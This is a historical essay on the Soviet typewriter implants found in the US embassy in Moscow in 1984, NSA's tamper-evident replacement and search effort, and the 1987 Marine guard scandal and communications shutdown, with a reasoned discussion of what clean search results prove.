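Searchers found implants only in typewriters. The replacement removed six of the thirteen bugged typewriters in Moscow and left seven in use. It did not touch the three bugged typewriters in Leningrad, because the plan covered only the embassy. If the factory had sold its last fifty typewriters to someone else, all sixteen would have stayed in place, and NSA would have brought home tons of equipment and found no bugs in it.

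Starting with the most sensitive offices helped. If NSA had replaced fifty typewriters at random, it would have expected to remove only two or three bugged ones. Replacing a fifth of the typewriters was enough to discover the Soviet operation, but the other seven bugged ones stayed in the embassy until searchers, who by then knew what to look for, examined the rest.

### What each safeguard could detect

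NSA prepared the replacements in four trailers on its own grounds. In the first trailer, technicians tested whether each machine worked, to avoid breakdowns in Moscow, where the team would have no time for repairs. Testing also made it less likely that someone would later have to open a machine and disturb the evidence of whether anyone had tampered with it. The test could not reveal a good implant, since the embassy's bugged typewriters had typed normally for years.

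In the second trailer, staff X-rayed every item, took it apart and recorded anything unusual. These records became the known-good standard, which inspectors could compare with the same item when it came back from Moscow. The comparison would show a part that someone had added or changed in the meantime, but not an implant that was already there when NSA took the first X-ray, because the implant would be part of the standard. Comparing several machines of the same model could reveal such an implant, unless an adversary had altered them all in the same way.

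The third trailer was for special procedures that Maneki does not describe, and the fourth was for storage.

Some machines received a conformal coating, a layer over their components that would show if anyone had disturbed them. The Soviets had hidden the typewriter implant in a metal support bar, so coating only the electrical parts would not have revealed it.

NSA sealed the equipment in plastic bags that it believed nobody could reproduce in the Soviet Union, so an intruder who cut one open could not replace it with a matching bag. The bags would not reveal tampering that happened before NSA sealed a machine or after the team unpacked it in Moscow. Johnson says the shipping boxes also had tamper sensors.

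Workers put the boxes in crates and stapled burlap around the crates to mark them as diplomatic cargo, which Soviet customs officials were not supposed to inspect. This closed the gap that the KGB had used for the typewriters, as long as the Soviets respected the rules. In case they did not, the staples and the seals on the crates' straps had microscopic markings that a forger was unlikely to copy correctly. Someone could use these markings to spot a replaced staple, but only by examining it closely and knowing what the original looked like.

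The crates then went into trailers with light sensors, which recorded the date whenever someone opened the door. If a door had been opened on the wrong date, NSA would know which trailer to search. The sensors could not identify the intruder or show what he had touched, and they might have missed someone who worked in the dark.

The Armed Forces Courier Service took the equipment to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware. The regular crane for loading the plane was broken, and the flight was due to leave in three hours, so NSA rented another crane rather than store the equipment at the base. Two cleared couriers went with the shipment on a military flight to Frankfurt, where American personnel guarded it in a warehouse until Lufthansa aircraft took it to Moscow. Maneki says the equipment went in stages because the embassy had no room for ten tons at once, while Johnson says two chartered Airbuses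 carried it all.

Unlike seals, guards and couriers could notice an intruder and stop him. But they had to stay alert and honest, and they could vouch only for what they had seen. Seals and sensors provided a separate check on them. If a courier fell asleep or took a bribe, a broken seal could still show that someone had opened a crate.

In Moscow, an NSA employee put alarms and sensors in the attic, where equipment stayed overnight, and ran the wires down to the Marine guards on the sixth floor. An alarm could bring the guards while an intruder was still there. The alarms protected the equipment only until the team carried it down to the offices.

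Once a machine was in use, the bags, crates and trailer sensors no longer protected it. Any coating NSA had applied was still there, and NSA still had its X-rays of the machine and its notes. The agency planned to bring equipment back periodically and compare it with these records. This could reveal tampering in the embassy, but a bug fitted soon after one examination could work until the next.

An outsider would have had to get past several of these safeguards without leaving a trace. An insider with access to NSA's bags, marked staples and records could more easily have opened a crate, resealed it with genuine materials and changed the records to match.

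As far as NSA could tell, nobody tampered with the shipments in either direction. This is NSA's judgment of its own work, but the layers of protection make it more credible than a clean result from an ordinary bug sweep. Soviet engineers had designed their implants to escape the usual sweeping tools, but a seal could show that someone had opened a box even if a sweep would miss the implant inside.

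The embassy did not keep up the same standard afterward. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence visited in December 1985 and found that people often shut off the alarms in secure areas and sometimes left the doors open. The embassy was also storing a new alarm system in an unsecured place, where an adversary could have altered it before it was installed. By late 1986 the embassy had new locks and alarms and was handling incoming equipment more carefully, but the committee still considered an equipment warehouse hard to secure.

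### Money, training and new rules

After the discovery, the Senate committee approved an extra $50 million for security at American missions abroad and wanted the CIA to administer it. The State Department objected, and Congress cut the sum to $35 million and named the department as one of the agencies to receive it. The committee dates the $35 million to fiscal year 1985, while Maneki dates it to 1986 and says it went to the director of central intelligence. The committee is probably the better source, since it wrote in 1987 about a bill it had helped to pass.

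The State Department spent part of the money on safer ways to buy, store, transport, install and repair office equipment for Moscow and other missions. For fiscal year 1988 it asked for another $15 million to keep equipment secure from purchase through installation and repair. Repairs needed protection too, because a technician who opened a typewriter to fix it could also have put an implant in it.

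In 1988 the department built a facility to inspect and pack all the equipment it sent overseas for handling unencrypted text. This included every typewriter, whether or not it was marked for classified work.

Before 1984, NSA's program for making tampering visible was small compared with the CIA's. Gunman and other spy cases made NSA's customers more interested in tamper detection, and NSA technicians invented new seals, including hologram and prism labels that an adversary could not easily copy after removing them from a package. In May 1989 NSA combined this work in a new division, which had a branch for teaching customers how to use the products.

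A visit to a Navy ship in the spring of 1984 had shown why the people who handled code material needed training. An NSA chemist asked the man in charge of code material on the USS *Mount Whitney* where he kept it. He showed her the plastic bags in which NSA had sent the tamper-proof canisters and said the bags were great for storing fish bait. He had also taken all of the material out of its canister at once instead of only that day's key, so the canister could no longer show whether anyone had touched the rest. The chemist did not blame him, since NSA had never trained him.

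The discoveries in Moscow gave diplomatic couriers more to carry. Crawley says that after 1984 they began taking equipment that the government had bought and tested in the United States to every place where staff might handle sensitive information. When a courier flies, the service tries to have two cleared Americans at each handover. An escort watches the cargo door until the plane leaves, and another meets the plane when it lands. The courier flies with the cargo in case the plane is diverted.

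The written rules also address the moments when cargo is out of sight. One State Department rule requires the courier to get off first at every stop and stand under the aircraft to watch the hold. The department's *Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 12* (2005) allows the courier service to send a second courier where the host country's procedures could separate a shipment from its escort. If the courier has to store classified pouches overnight and cannot get a signature for each one, he must keep control of them himself.

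The current federal regulation on buying such equipment, the State Department's *Secure Procurement for Controlled Access Areas*, is very short. It directs posts to the department's acquisitions office and to guidance the department issues from time to time. Controlled access areas are the parts of a mission with the tightest security, where staff work with classified material.

The State Department's *5 FAH-2 H-830 Procurement* (2007) is more detailed. It aims to prevent an adversary from knowing which item to alter. Officials must not tell the seller where the equipment is going, and the post must not know who the seller is until everything has reached a secure facility. The handbook allows three ways to buy:

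- **Random purchase.** A cleared American chooses a seller at random, usually from three or more, picks items off the shelf and takes them away immediately. Only posts that face a low or medium threat of technical spying may buy electronics this way.
- **Purchase in another country.** The post sends a classified telegram to an American mission elsewhere, which buys an item at random and ships it securely.
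- **Purchase in the United States.** The department's buyers order the goods and send them through a secure warehouse. Equipment for a post's communications center must come this way.

Choosing equipment at random makes an attack much harder. If a shop has a hundred identical printers and an embassy buyer picks one at random, an adversary who has altered a single printer has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting it into the embassy. To be sure of success, he would have to alter all of them, and each extra implant would increase the risk of discovery. The KGB could target the Moscow typewriters much more easily because the freight was already addressed to the embassy.

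Under the State Department's *12 FAM 350 Construction Security, Construction Materials, and Transit Security* (1994), materials are secure after purchase only while cleared Americans or approved technical devices control them continuously. An escorted shipment counts as compromised once it leaves the escort's custody or sight, even if nobody finds signs of tampering. Staff may still use the items in a controlled access area if they can reinspect them by approved means and get authorization. Items of a kind they cannot inspect must stay out of that area.

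A State Department handbook applies similar rules to storage and repair. Equipment for controlled access areas must be kept behind locks and alarms or guarded 24 hours a day by cleared personnel. Only authorized and cleared people may repair the department's telecommunications equipment, and staff must report any suspect item to the post's security officer.

These rules would probably have stopped the KGB from altering a typewriter meant for a controlled access area, but they were weaker for the rest of the building. The 1994 rules let staff use compromised materials outside the controlled areas, even materials they could not inspect. The 2007 handbook let posts deal directly with sellers of communications equipment for those uncontrolled areas and ship it by commercial courier or international mail. The reasoning is that people do not handle classified material in those offices, and protecting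 every lamp and telephone would cost a great deal. But by Johnson's account, the agricultural attaché's typewriter had been among the most useful to the Soviets.

### The Soviet rule for typewriters

The Soviets had a stricter rule for their own embassies than the Americans had for theirs. It required staff to do classified work on manual typewriters, which were sent by pouch and stored in sealed containers. Soviet security officers were therefore guarding against the same kind of attack that the KGB was carrying out on the Americans.

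A manual typewriter has no power supply for a bug to use and no electrical parts to hide one among. Using manual typewriters would have ruled out the later implants, which ran on mains power, but not every bug, because the earliest typewriter implants had their own batteries. To plant a bug, the Soviets also needed control of the equipment during transport and storage, which the pouch and the sealed container prevented.

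The American rule had covered only the transport of equipment that someone had correctly marked for classified work. If a clerk sent a typewriter with the office furniture, no later step would catch the mistake. Under the Soviet rule, any typewriter that arrived outside the pouch was suspect, and an electric one was unsuitable for secrets however it had arrived.

The Soviet approach was somewhat slower and less convenient, and it would have been hard to extend to an embassy that also depended on computers, copiers and teletypes. But a person can draft a sensitive message without a machine. Johnson reports that Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow in the late 1980s, refused to type his messages on an electric typewriter and wrote his drafts by hand.

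## Searching the old equipment and what a clean result would have meant

The embassy's old equipment went to NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Technicians there X-rayed each item and compared the image with a known-good standard for that model. Any difference might be an implant.

If searchers find nothing, the machine may be clean, or it may have an implant that their method cannot detect. To show that it is clean, they need a method that would have found any implant present. That requires a known-clean machine of exactly the same version for comparison and a way to see into every part where a bug could fit. American inspectors had searched typewriters in Moscow before 1984 and found nothing, and the typewriters stayed in use.

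### The antenna in the chimney

In May 1978 Americans found a Soviet antenna inside a chimney of the old chancery. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1978) describes it as similar to a Soviet television antenna, near the top of the seventh floor and pointing northeast. Pulleys could raise and lower it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The ingenuity of spies* (2020). The antenna fed a white box marked "12V", which the embassy thought was probably a preamplifier. Preamplifiers strengthen weak incoming signals, so if the embassy was right, the antenna was there to receive signals. Cables ran down the shaft and into the basement of the Soviet building next door.

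Three more cables ran through a tunnel to that building. The technicians thought they carried radio signals but could not rule out electric power. In a second *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1978), Jack Matlock, who was running the embassy in the ambassador's absence, asked whether his staff could cut samples from the cables. They also wanted to retrieve a device in a plastic bag where some trip wires ended. They planned to pull it out with a rope while everyone stayed out of the tunnel, in case a trip wire set off explosives or gas. Matlock favored trying. Washington was more cautious about the penetration in general. In its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1978), the State Department told the embassy not to break through any barriers, because the risks outweighed the potential gains.

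The Soviets remained interested in the site. In June, according to another State Department *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, staff heard what sounded like jackhammers behind the walls at the base of the shaft and suspected the Soviets were trying to break in. A Soviet agency also demanded that the embassy restore the chimney to its original condition.

Maneki says the intelligence agencies never worked out what the antenna was for. Its size later suggested a link to the typewriter implants, but nobody has proved one.

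Even in 1978, a receiving antenna was a good reason to look for transmitters. Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer who visited Moscow that year, recorded short radio bursts that sounded like clicks and pops but could not find their source (Kolbe describes the visit in *BOOK REVIEW*). The CIA and the State Department, which were responsible for embassy security, doubted that there were any transmitters. IEEE Spectrum reports that regular scans for bug signals had found nothing.

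### The X-rays of 1978

In 1978, a technician X-rayed only the typewriters' switch, motor and the capacitor that helped the motor start, because he assumed that any bug would involve the power supply. According to Maneki, he missed the implants because they ran on batteries at the time.

According to her own delivery dates, this was true of only three of the four bugged typewriters then in Moscow. The fourth had arrived in November 1977 and ran on mains power. The technician may not have examined it, or its switch may have looked normal, since only some implants came with an altered switch.

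The technician could have X-rayed the power parts of every typewriter in the building and still missed the implants in the three battery-powered machines, because those implants were in the keyboard.

The other searches should not have added much confidence either, because finding nothing with several methods is usually stronger evidence that a building is clean when the methods are unrelated. The Soviets had designed the implant to escape both the American teams' junction detectors and their radio equipment, so if one method missed it, the other probably would too.

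Maneki mentions other signs that the Soviets were exploiting typewriters but does not describe them, and says the State Department did nothing to protect the machines.

### The search at Fort Meade

About 25 people took part in the 1984 search, working six days a week. The head of the division limited the number so that people would not get in each other's way and miss something. They examined the cipher machines in a laboratory building and most of the other equipment in trailers.

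The searchers examined the cipher machines first. Crypto Museum says they removed and X-rayed every circuit board, although the Soviets were unlikely to have bugged these machines, which normally stood in a shielded room under Marine guard. Starting there was still reasonable, because a bug in a cipher machine could have done great damage. Many of the searchers expected to find the bug in this equipment.

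The searchers found nothing for two months. Deeley, who had staked NSA's reputation on the project, replaced its manager and offered $5,000 to anyone who found a bug.

Film was also running short. For each X-ray, the searchers pointed a small portable machine at the floor and put a sheet of Polaroid film under the item. One analyst, who had been urging colleagues to take fewer X-rays, recalled that Polaroid made only about 3,000 sheets a year and that the team had already used 10,000.

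Michael Arneson, the technician who found the first implant, often worked alone in a trailer at night and on weekends. When he got to the typewriters, he took one apart to see where a bug could fit, so that he could take fewer but clearer X-rays of the important sections. On the evening of Monday, July 23, he noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw many circuits around the keyboard.

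The next morning, engineers argued about whether this was a bug or an anomaly. Some typewriters had memory by then, which could have explained the extra circuits. Comparing the machine with an ordinary Selectric could show that it was different, but not whether IBM or the KGB had changed it. The engineers decided that it was probably a bug because so many of the circuits were inside the metal support bar.

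Arneson said he found the bug by luck, and that after so many hours of looking at X-rays he could easily have missed it. He was also lucky that the Soviets had changed their design. In both 1978 and 1984, a technician X-rayed a typewriter's power switch. By 1984 most of the Moscow implants ran on mains power, and some had an altered switch. If the Soviets had used only batteries, there would have been no extra coil in the switch to notice. Arneson might still have X-rayed the right part of the keyboard, but he X-rayed the whole machine only after seeing the coil.

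In the internal version of Maneki's history, the analyst who had wanted to save film says, "Thank goodness Mike ignored my advice", because nobody could have seen the bug without X-rays.

Only three of the thirteen bugged typewriters in Moscow ran on batteries, so at least three of the six in the shipment must have run on mains power. The searchers may therefore have had more than one chance to notice an altered switch.

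### Charles Gandy's part in the discovery

Eric Haseltine, a former director of research at NSA, gives Gandy a much larger role in his 2019 book *The Spy in Moscow Station*, which relies heavily on interviews with Gandy. The first chapter, "Our Spies Are Dying," opens in March 1978 with Gus Hathaway, the head of the CIA's station in Moscow. The KGB had arrested two of the CIA's Soviet sources the year before, and Hathaway was considering asking for help finding the leak from NSA, which later sent Gandy.

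Gandy went home without an answer but kept pressing the case. According to IEEE Spectrum, the CIA sent him a "cease and desist" letter, and he could act decisively only once he had President Reagan's authorization. In this version, Gunman ended a search that Gandy had begun six years earlier.

Maneki's account starts with the foreign government's warning in August 1983. She says Deeley and the chief of a research division called R9 led the planning. She does not name the chief, but Kolbe says Gandy rose to lead R9, so she may mean him. She says a technician from a different division found the implant, and R9's experts joined the next day.

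The two versions also differ on how the bug was found. Boing Boing's *Ingenious Cold War keylogger the Russians used to bug Selectric typewriters* (2019) quotes IEEE Spectrum's account, in which a technician noticed the coil and Gandy believed it was a transformer powering something else in the typewriter. Maneki says the technician X-rayed the rest of the machine the same evening, before anyone else knew. Both could be right if Gandy worked out the coil's purpose afterward. The Strategy Bridge reports that Haseltine's book has Arneson suspecting the typewriters while his colleagues concentrated on code machines. In Maneki's history, Arneson and his colleagues simply reached the typewriters after finishing the cipher equipment.

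Maneki is probably more reliable on the discovery, because she uses interviews with the people in the trailers. She says much less about the years before 1983, when Gandy was trying to persuade other agencies that the embassy had a problem.

NSA's Hall of Honor tribute, *Charles L. Gandy*, does not mention Gunman, but it says that most details of his work must remain classified, so it does not settle how much credit he deserves. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *In Memoriam Registry Honorees* credits him with uncovering the KGB's device and cites Haseltine's book.

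Kolbe, a former CIA station chief, finds the book's descriptions of Gandy's technical work convincing. But he objects that Haseltine gives too little attention to the foreign warning, which Kolbe attributes to the French and considers essential to the discovery. Kolbe has his old agency to defend, but Maneki supports him on this point, calling the warning the catalyst for NSA's plan.

Gandy was right about hidden transmitters in the embassy, but finding them did not explain the arrests. The bugged typewriters were probably not the leak that worried Hathaway. The Strategy Bridge says human sources had betrayed most of the lost agents, including one of the two arrested in 1977, whom a Czech translator had given away. Kolbe knows of no serious suggestion that the implants exposed any CIA source. Haseltine, quoted in the New York Journal of Books' *The Spy in Moscow Station*, calls the bugs "somewhat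 helpful" to the KGB in identifying CIA officers but far from necessary.

### Teaching others to find the implant

After the discovery, NSA's engineers took apart a bugged typewriter and an ordinary one side by side, filming and photographing each part. This gave them a list of the differences between a bugged Selectric and a clean one, which they had lacked in the first two months.

The altered support bar and the magnets were more useful signs of a bug than the altered switch, because every bugged typewriter had the first two and only some had the third. An inspector who checked only for the coil that Arneson had noticed would have missed every battery-powered machine.

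NSA trained people from other agencies to inspect typewriters by eye and by X-ray, and they found the other ten bugged ones. The three bugged machines in Leningrad all ran on batteries, so the inspectors cannot have relied on the power switch to find them.

The work also went faster. The notes to Maneki's history cite an NSA report of October 18, 1984, for the delivery dates of the Moscow machines, and another of October 25 for those in Leningrad. So NSA had identified all sixteen bugged machines within about three months of finding the first.

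After July 23, inspectors could go straight to one bar in one kind of typewriter instead of considering any unfamiliar part in any machine. The Moscow embassy had about 206 typewriters besides the 44 in the shipment. If one sheet of film per machine was enough to show the bar, inspectors could have checked all 206 with about 2 percent of the film that NSA had already used. A pocket compass might also have helped, because it could have reacted to the six strong magnets, though Maneki mentions only visual and X-ray inspection.

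The training was less useful against other designs. The bug in the foreign embassy was very different from the ones in the American typewriters, so the Soviets had at least two kinds. A normal support bar was good evidence that a typewriter lacked the implant inspectors were trained to find, but weak evidence that it contained no other bug.

### The odds of finding nothing

If 13 of the embassy's 250 typewriters had implants and NSA had chosen the 44 in the shipment at random, the expected number of bugged typewriters in the shipment would be 44 × 13 ÷ 250, or about 2.3.

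The shipment might also have contained none. To find the chance of this, imagine assigning the thirteen implants to typewriters one at a time. The first has 206 chances in 250 of going to a typewriter that stays in Moscow. If it does, the second has 205 chances in 249, and so on:

(206/250) × (205/249) × … × (194/238) ≈ 0.075

If NSA had picked 44 of the embassy's roughly 250 typewriters at random, it would have had about a 7.5 percent chance of missing all thirteen bugged ones. This assumes that searchers eventually found every bugged typewriter in the embassy and that the round figure of 250 is accurate.

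But NSA took its typewriters from the most sensitive offices, and a random choice would have produced six or more bugged ones only about 1.4 percent of the time. NSA's real chance of bringing back no bugged machines was below 7.5 percent if they were concentrated in those offices, and above that if the KGB had mainly bugged typewriters in less sensitive offices.

The calculation also assumes that the searchers would recognize every implant in front of them. The next table drops that assumption. Its last column is for an official who, before the search, thinks the Soviets are equally likely to have bugged thirteen typewriters or none.

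| Chance of spotting the implant in a bugged typewriter | Chance of finding nothing if 13 of 250 are bugged | Official's estimate that the embassy has bugged typewriters, after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.5% | 7% |
| 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 79% | 44% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

A clean result from a perfect inspection should lower the official's estimate from 50 percent to 7 percent. If the inspection cannot detect the implant, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, because the search would have found nothing either way. The 1978 X-rays could not detect the implants in the battery-powered typewriters.

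The middle rows treat each bugged typewriter as a separate chance to find an implant. This is reasonable if searchers miss implants because they are tired, as Arneson feared he might have been, but not if they never X-ray the part that contains the implant, because then they will miss it in every machine. An official who did not know which mistake the searchers were making could easily trust a large search too much.

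Inspecting a sample is also likely to miss a small attack. If the Soviets had bugged only one typewriter, even a perfect inspection of 44 machines chosen at random would have missed it 82 percent of the time. Inspectors would have had to examine all 250 to rule out a single implant.

If Arneson had missed the coil and nobody else had noticed an implant, NSA would have spent months searching eleven tons of equipment and found nothing. Officials at the State Department and the CIA who doubted the threat could have cited the largest search yet as evidence that they were right. The field inspectors would not have known to examine the support bar, and the other ten bugged typewriters would probably have stayed in use.

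The searchers found no implants in the embassy's old copiers, printers, computers, teletypes or cipher machines. The evidence that the equipment was clean was probably strongest for the cipher machines, which were X-rayed board by board, and may have been weaker for some of the other equipment because NSA's diagrams were unreliable. But NSA had already replaced all of these machines, so a missed implant in one of them could no longer collect anything from the embassy. The embassy's security still depended on the inspectors being right about the roughly 200 typewriters that NSA had been unable to replace.

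## The 1987 communications shutdown and the cost of assuming the worst

In the spring of 1987 the United States stopped trusting the Moscow embassy's equipment for a second time, after a report that two Marine guards had let Soviet agents into the rooms where the machines stood. Officials acted on a presumption of compromise, meaning they treated the equipment as bugged because an adversary could have reached it, even though they had found no implant. Before the 1984 replacement, NSA had at least examined a Soviet bug from another country's embassy.

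### Two guards and two confessions

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree arrived in Moscow as an embassy guard in September 1984. He began an affair with Violetta Seina, a Soviet employee of the embassy, and she introduced him to her "Uncle Sasha", who worked for the KGB. According to ADST, Lonetree confessed on December 14, 1986, to the CIA's station chief in Vienna, his next post.

The State Department did not shut down the embassy's communications until late March, more than three months later. By then Navy investigators had a statement from a second guard, Corporal Arnold Bracy, who said he had helped Lonetree let KGB agents into the building. Time later reported that this statement convinced virtually the entire government.

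Bracy's statement mattered because Marines worked in pairs at night. *The Marine Spy Scandal* (Wilentz, 1987) describes how two guards went through the empty building, locked up stray documents and checked on each other. One corrupt guard could smuggle out papers but could hardly show visitors around without his partner noticing. Investigators suspected that Lonetree and Bracy had arranged to stand watch together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Suspected of Letting KGB Agents Into Embassy*.

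The Marine Corps alleged that Lonetree and Bracy had let Soviet agents into the defense attaché's office, the communications unit and other sensitive rooms. Bracy supposedly acted as lookout for about $1,000, and both men supposedly silenced alarms and lied about what set them off. *Embassy spies may have done more damage than Walkers* (Gertz, 1987) places the visits between January and March 1986. Wilentz has them starting in July 1985 and lasting up to four hours each. Gertz's dates are more plausible, because ADST puts the start of Lonetree's affair in November 1985.

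### The worst case, step by step

In its April 1987 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence set out a worst-case assessment:

1. Soviet agents had repeated access, for hours at a time, to the most sensitive areas of the embassy.
2. With that much time, they could have defeated the locks and alarms there.
3. Americans therefore had to presume that the Soviets had compromised the communications equipment and every document in the embassy.

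The third step follows fairly easily from the other two. NSA's engineers had estimated that a technician could fit a typewriter implant in half an hour, so a four-hour visit would have been enough to alter several machines. Code equipment was a harder target. Miler, a former CIA counterintelligence official, told Gertz that it was normally locked away from the Marines, but that KGB safecrackers could have reached it given enough time.

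Wilentz reports that KGB agents had opened ordinary embassy safes, often in less than half an hour. They had supposedly broken into both the bubble and the vault, a steel-walled area where CIA officers worked, in under two hours. But the two Marines had confirmed how easily the safes opened, so their account was not independent evidence of a break-in. If their statements were false, that detail was probably false too.

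The committee had better evidence that the embassy was vulnerable. The embassy's alarms depended on one Marine at the main guard post, so the Soviets could expose the whole building by recruiting very few people. A 1985 survey, described in The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Suspected Embassy Spying for Years* (1987), had found broken locks and miswired alarms that nobody had ever inspected. Couriers sometimes checked diplomatic pouches as airline baggage, and the Soviets repeatedly "lost" pouches for several days. The KGB might therefore have reached some embassy material without a Marine's help.

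All of this showed that a break-in was possible. The evidence that one had happened came mainly from the confessions, and the committee itself called the first step an assumption. Officials also pointed to the October 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Soviet negotiators had seemed to anticipate American positions. But good preparation or a leak from somewhere else would have looked much the same.

### Working by hand and by courier

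Secretary of State Shultz cut off all sensitive electronic communications with the embassy without first consulting President Reagan. American posts around the world sent their messages for Moscow to Frankfurt, and couriers carried them from there. Inside the embassy, the photocopier was off, and secretaries could not use electric typewriters, word processors or any other machine that gave off electronic signals.

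The embassy's secure rooms, the bubble and the vault, were also off limits for classified conversations, so staff wrote to each other on children's erasable slates. Time reports that they shielded the slates from possible hidden cameras and shredded any paper notes. William Brown, an ambassador whom Shultz sent to review the case, told ADST's interviewer that security officers sat beside the Marines on duty. Everyone assumed that the Soviets had compromised every room and piece of equipment.

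These methods avoided the machines, but they were slow, and a visiting secretary of state needed to reach Washington quickly. Shultz was due in Moscow on April 13. Workers hurriedly built two new secure rooms for him, each about eight feet by ten. Representative Dan Mica, who inspected the embassy, found the rooms' blueprints posted openly on a wall.

Shultz also brought a communications van, which staff called the "Winnebago". Technicians tested it in Washington for signals at the frequencies they thought the Soviet bugs used, and one said the van "radiated like a microwave". Presidents had long traveled with similar vans, so the test raised the possibility that the Soviets had overheard presidents too. Shultz still used the van to telephone Reagan from Moscow, according to Time.

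The presumption soon spread to other posts. The Marine Corps accused Sergeant John Weirick of letting KGB agents into the Leningrad consulate in 1982, and the State Department also cut off the consulate's electronic communications. American diplomats elsewhere in Eastern Europe wrote sensitive messages in longhand. Chester Crocker, an assistant secretary of state traveling in southern Africa, withheld his reports until he could deliver them himself.

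### The bill

Shultz asked Congress for $25 million to replace the security systems at the Moscow and Vienna embassies. By the week after his visit, the State Department had replaced five communications centers, two in Vienna and one each in Moscow, Leningrad and Brasilia, at a cost of $5 million per center. That total was also $25 million, but it covered different things from Shultz's request.

The department was meanwhile preparing a further funding request with the CIA and NSA to remove, replace and analyze suspect equipment, and to examine and renovate suspect rooms. Time's *Holes in A Spy Scandal* puts the total cost of replacing security and communications equipment, in Moscow and elsewhere, at $100 million. Time's *No Entry* gives more than $100 million, but includes the worldwide investigation of the guards. Mica's later figure of about $50 million was for upgrading the Moscow embassy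 alone. These sums overlap, so they cannot be added together, and some of the money paid for improvements the embassy needed anyway.

The investigation was also burdensome in other ways. The State Department ordered all 28 guards recalled from Moscow and all six from Leningrad. By late April investigators had questioned more than 600 soldiers and civilian officials. Bracy spent three months in custody.

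### What became of the charges

The case for a break-in weakened within weeks. Bracy took back his statement and said Navy investigators had coerced it from him during three days of interrogation, according to Time.

On May 15 Lieutenant General Frank Petersen dropped 11 of the 24 charges against Lonetree, including one that he had let Soviet agents into the embassy. The evidence for that charge was mostly inadmissible hearsay. *Marine Ex-Guard at Embassy To Be Tried for Espionage* (Moore, 1987) quotes a Marine official as saying that the investigation was still open and that prosecutors could bring the charge again.

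In June the Marine Corps dropped the case against Bracy because prosecutors had too little independent evidence to support his statement. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Marines drop charges against Bracy for lack of evidence*, Bracy says a Soviet cook at the embassy tried to recruit him in June 1986, and that he refused and told his commander. He admits he met her again about three weeks later and did not report it. If he is right about the date, the first approach came months after the alleged break-ins.

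The other cases did not establish a break-in either. The Los Angeles Times' *Military Statute of Limitations Expires* reports that the Marine Corps announced Weirick's release because the military time limit for prosecuting him had passed. A court-martial cleared a fourth Marine, Staff Sergeant Robert Stufflebeam, of all the major charges he faced over his contacts with women in Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Embassy Marine Cleared of All Major Charges*.

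Lonetree was nevertheless a spy. On August 21, 1987, a military jury convicted him on 13 counts. According to the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review's opinion in *United States v. Lonetree*, the counts were for identifying American intelligence officers to the Soviets, giving them floor plans of the Moscow and Vienna embassies, conspiring to do both, and failing to report his contacts. The court called the evidence overwhelming, but none of the counts it lists involved letting anyone into a building. The jury sentenced him to 30 years, which a general reduced to 25, and he served nine.

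### Whether anyone found an implant

American technicians searched the embassy for several weeks in the spring of 1987. *The Art of High-Tech Snooping* (Church, 1987) quotes one source as saying that they had found "not a microphone, not a transmitter, not even a wire". American experts remained virtually certain that the bugs were there, and took the result as a sign of how well the Soviets had hidden them.

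A failed search can be consistent with a well-hidden bug, but it should not make anyone more confident that there is one. The experts' one positive sign was a set of audio-frequency emissions that technicians thought came from the coding equipment. The technicians suspected a device that let the KGB read messages before and after encryption. But the "Winnebago" had also given off signals, and nobody had suggested that the KGB had been inside it. Electronic equipment can leak signals without an implant, so the emissions were a reason to take the coding machines apart but weak evidence of what was in them.

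A laboratory examination could have settled much more, because analysts could compare any machine NSA had sent to Moscow in 1984 with the X-rays and notes the agency had made before sending it. The searchers at Fort Meade had no such records for the embassy's old equipment.

The government does not appear to have published what the analysts found. The best public indication is a statement that Robert Lamb, the State Department's head of diplomatic security, made in May 1988, after technicians had swept the building and removed typewriters, computers and other equipment. He said there was no evidence that Marines had let the Soviets into the embassy, according to Stars and Stripes' *Embassy problems unlikely to be discussed at Summit* (1988). Lamb would probably not have said this if the laboratory had found implants that only an intruder could have fitted. His statement doesn't rule out implants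 that the KGB had fitted while the equipment was in transit, and he had an interest in showing that the embassy's problems were under control.

### Whether investigators still believed in a break-in

Officials did not all reach the same conclusion. Reagan appointed a panel under Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, which worked from May to July 1987. It concluded that what happened might never be known, but that conditions at the embassy would have allowed the alleged break-ins. Stars and Stripes' *Secret report calls Moscow embassy seedy* (1988) reports that in February 1988 the Naval Investigative Service still had eight other open espionage-related cases against Marines that had come out of polygraph tests.

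The New York Times (1987) found that the investigators had broken their own rules in trying to prove that Marines let Soviet agents into the embassy. It also found that the damage was smaller than the administration had said.

In 1989 the journalist Ronald Kessler argued in his book *Moscow Station* that the KGB had penetrated the embassy after all. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Embassy Decor* treats the book as sensational. Another argument for a break-in relied on Vitaly Yurchenko, a Soviet defector who was talking to the Americans in August 1985. Wise (1989) points out that Yurchenko could not have known then about a seduction that happened months later.

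The break-in probably never happened, but no court tested the accusation, and the lack of admissible evidence does not prove that the guards kept everyone out.

### Reasonable precaution or expensive mistake

Stopping the traffic was reasonable given what officials knew in late March. One guard had admitted working with the KGB, which turned out to be true, and another had said that the two of them let its agents into the embassy. Officials also knew from the bugged typewriters that the Soviets could build implants that American inspectors missed for years. The collapse of the charges doesn't show that the shutdown was wrong, because prosecutors need evidence that a court will accept, while an official can reasonably stop using a code machine if there is a serious chance that someone has altered it.

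The decision to replace the equipment is harder to judge, because it cost far more than sending couriers. Suppose an official thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the five communications centers contained implants. Spending $25 million to replace the equipment would be worthwhile if the implants would otherwise have done more than $250 million of harm. With arms-control talks under way, many officials would have thought the spending justified. But the review of the 1964 microphones had found very little harm from years of leaked telegrams, so it was not obvious that the harm would be that large.

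The confessions were also a poor basis for spending so much. The embassy could have stopped using couriers and slates at any time, but the department could not recover the money it spent on new communications centers. It could have kept using couriers for a few more weeks while investigators checked Bracy's story. The embassy would have worked slowly in the meantime, and Shultz would have depended even more on a van that leaked signals.

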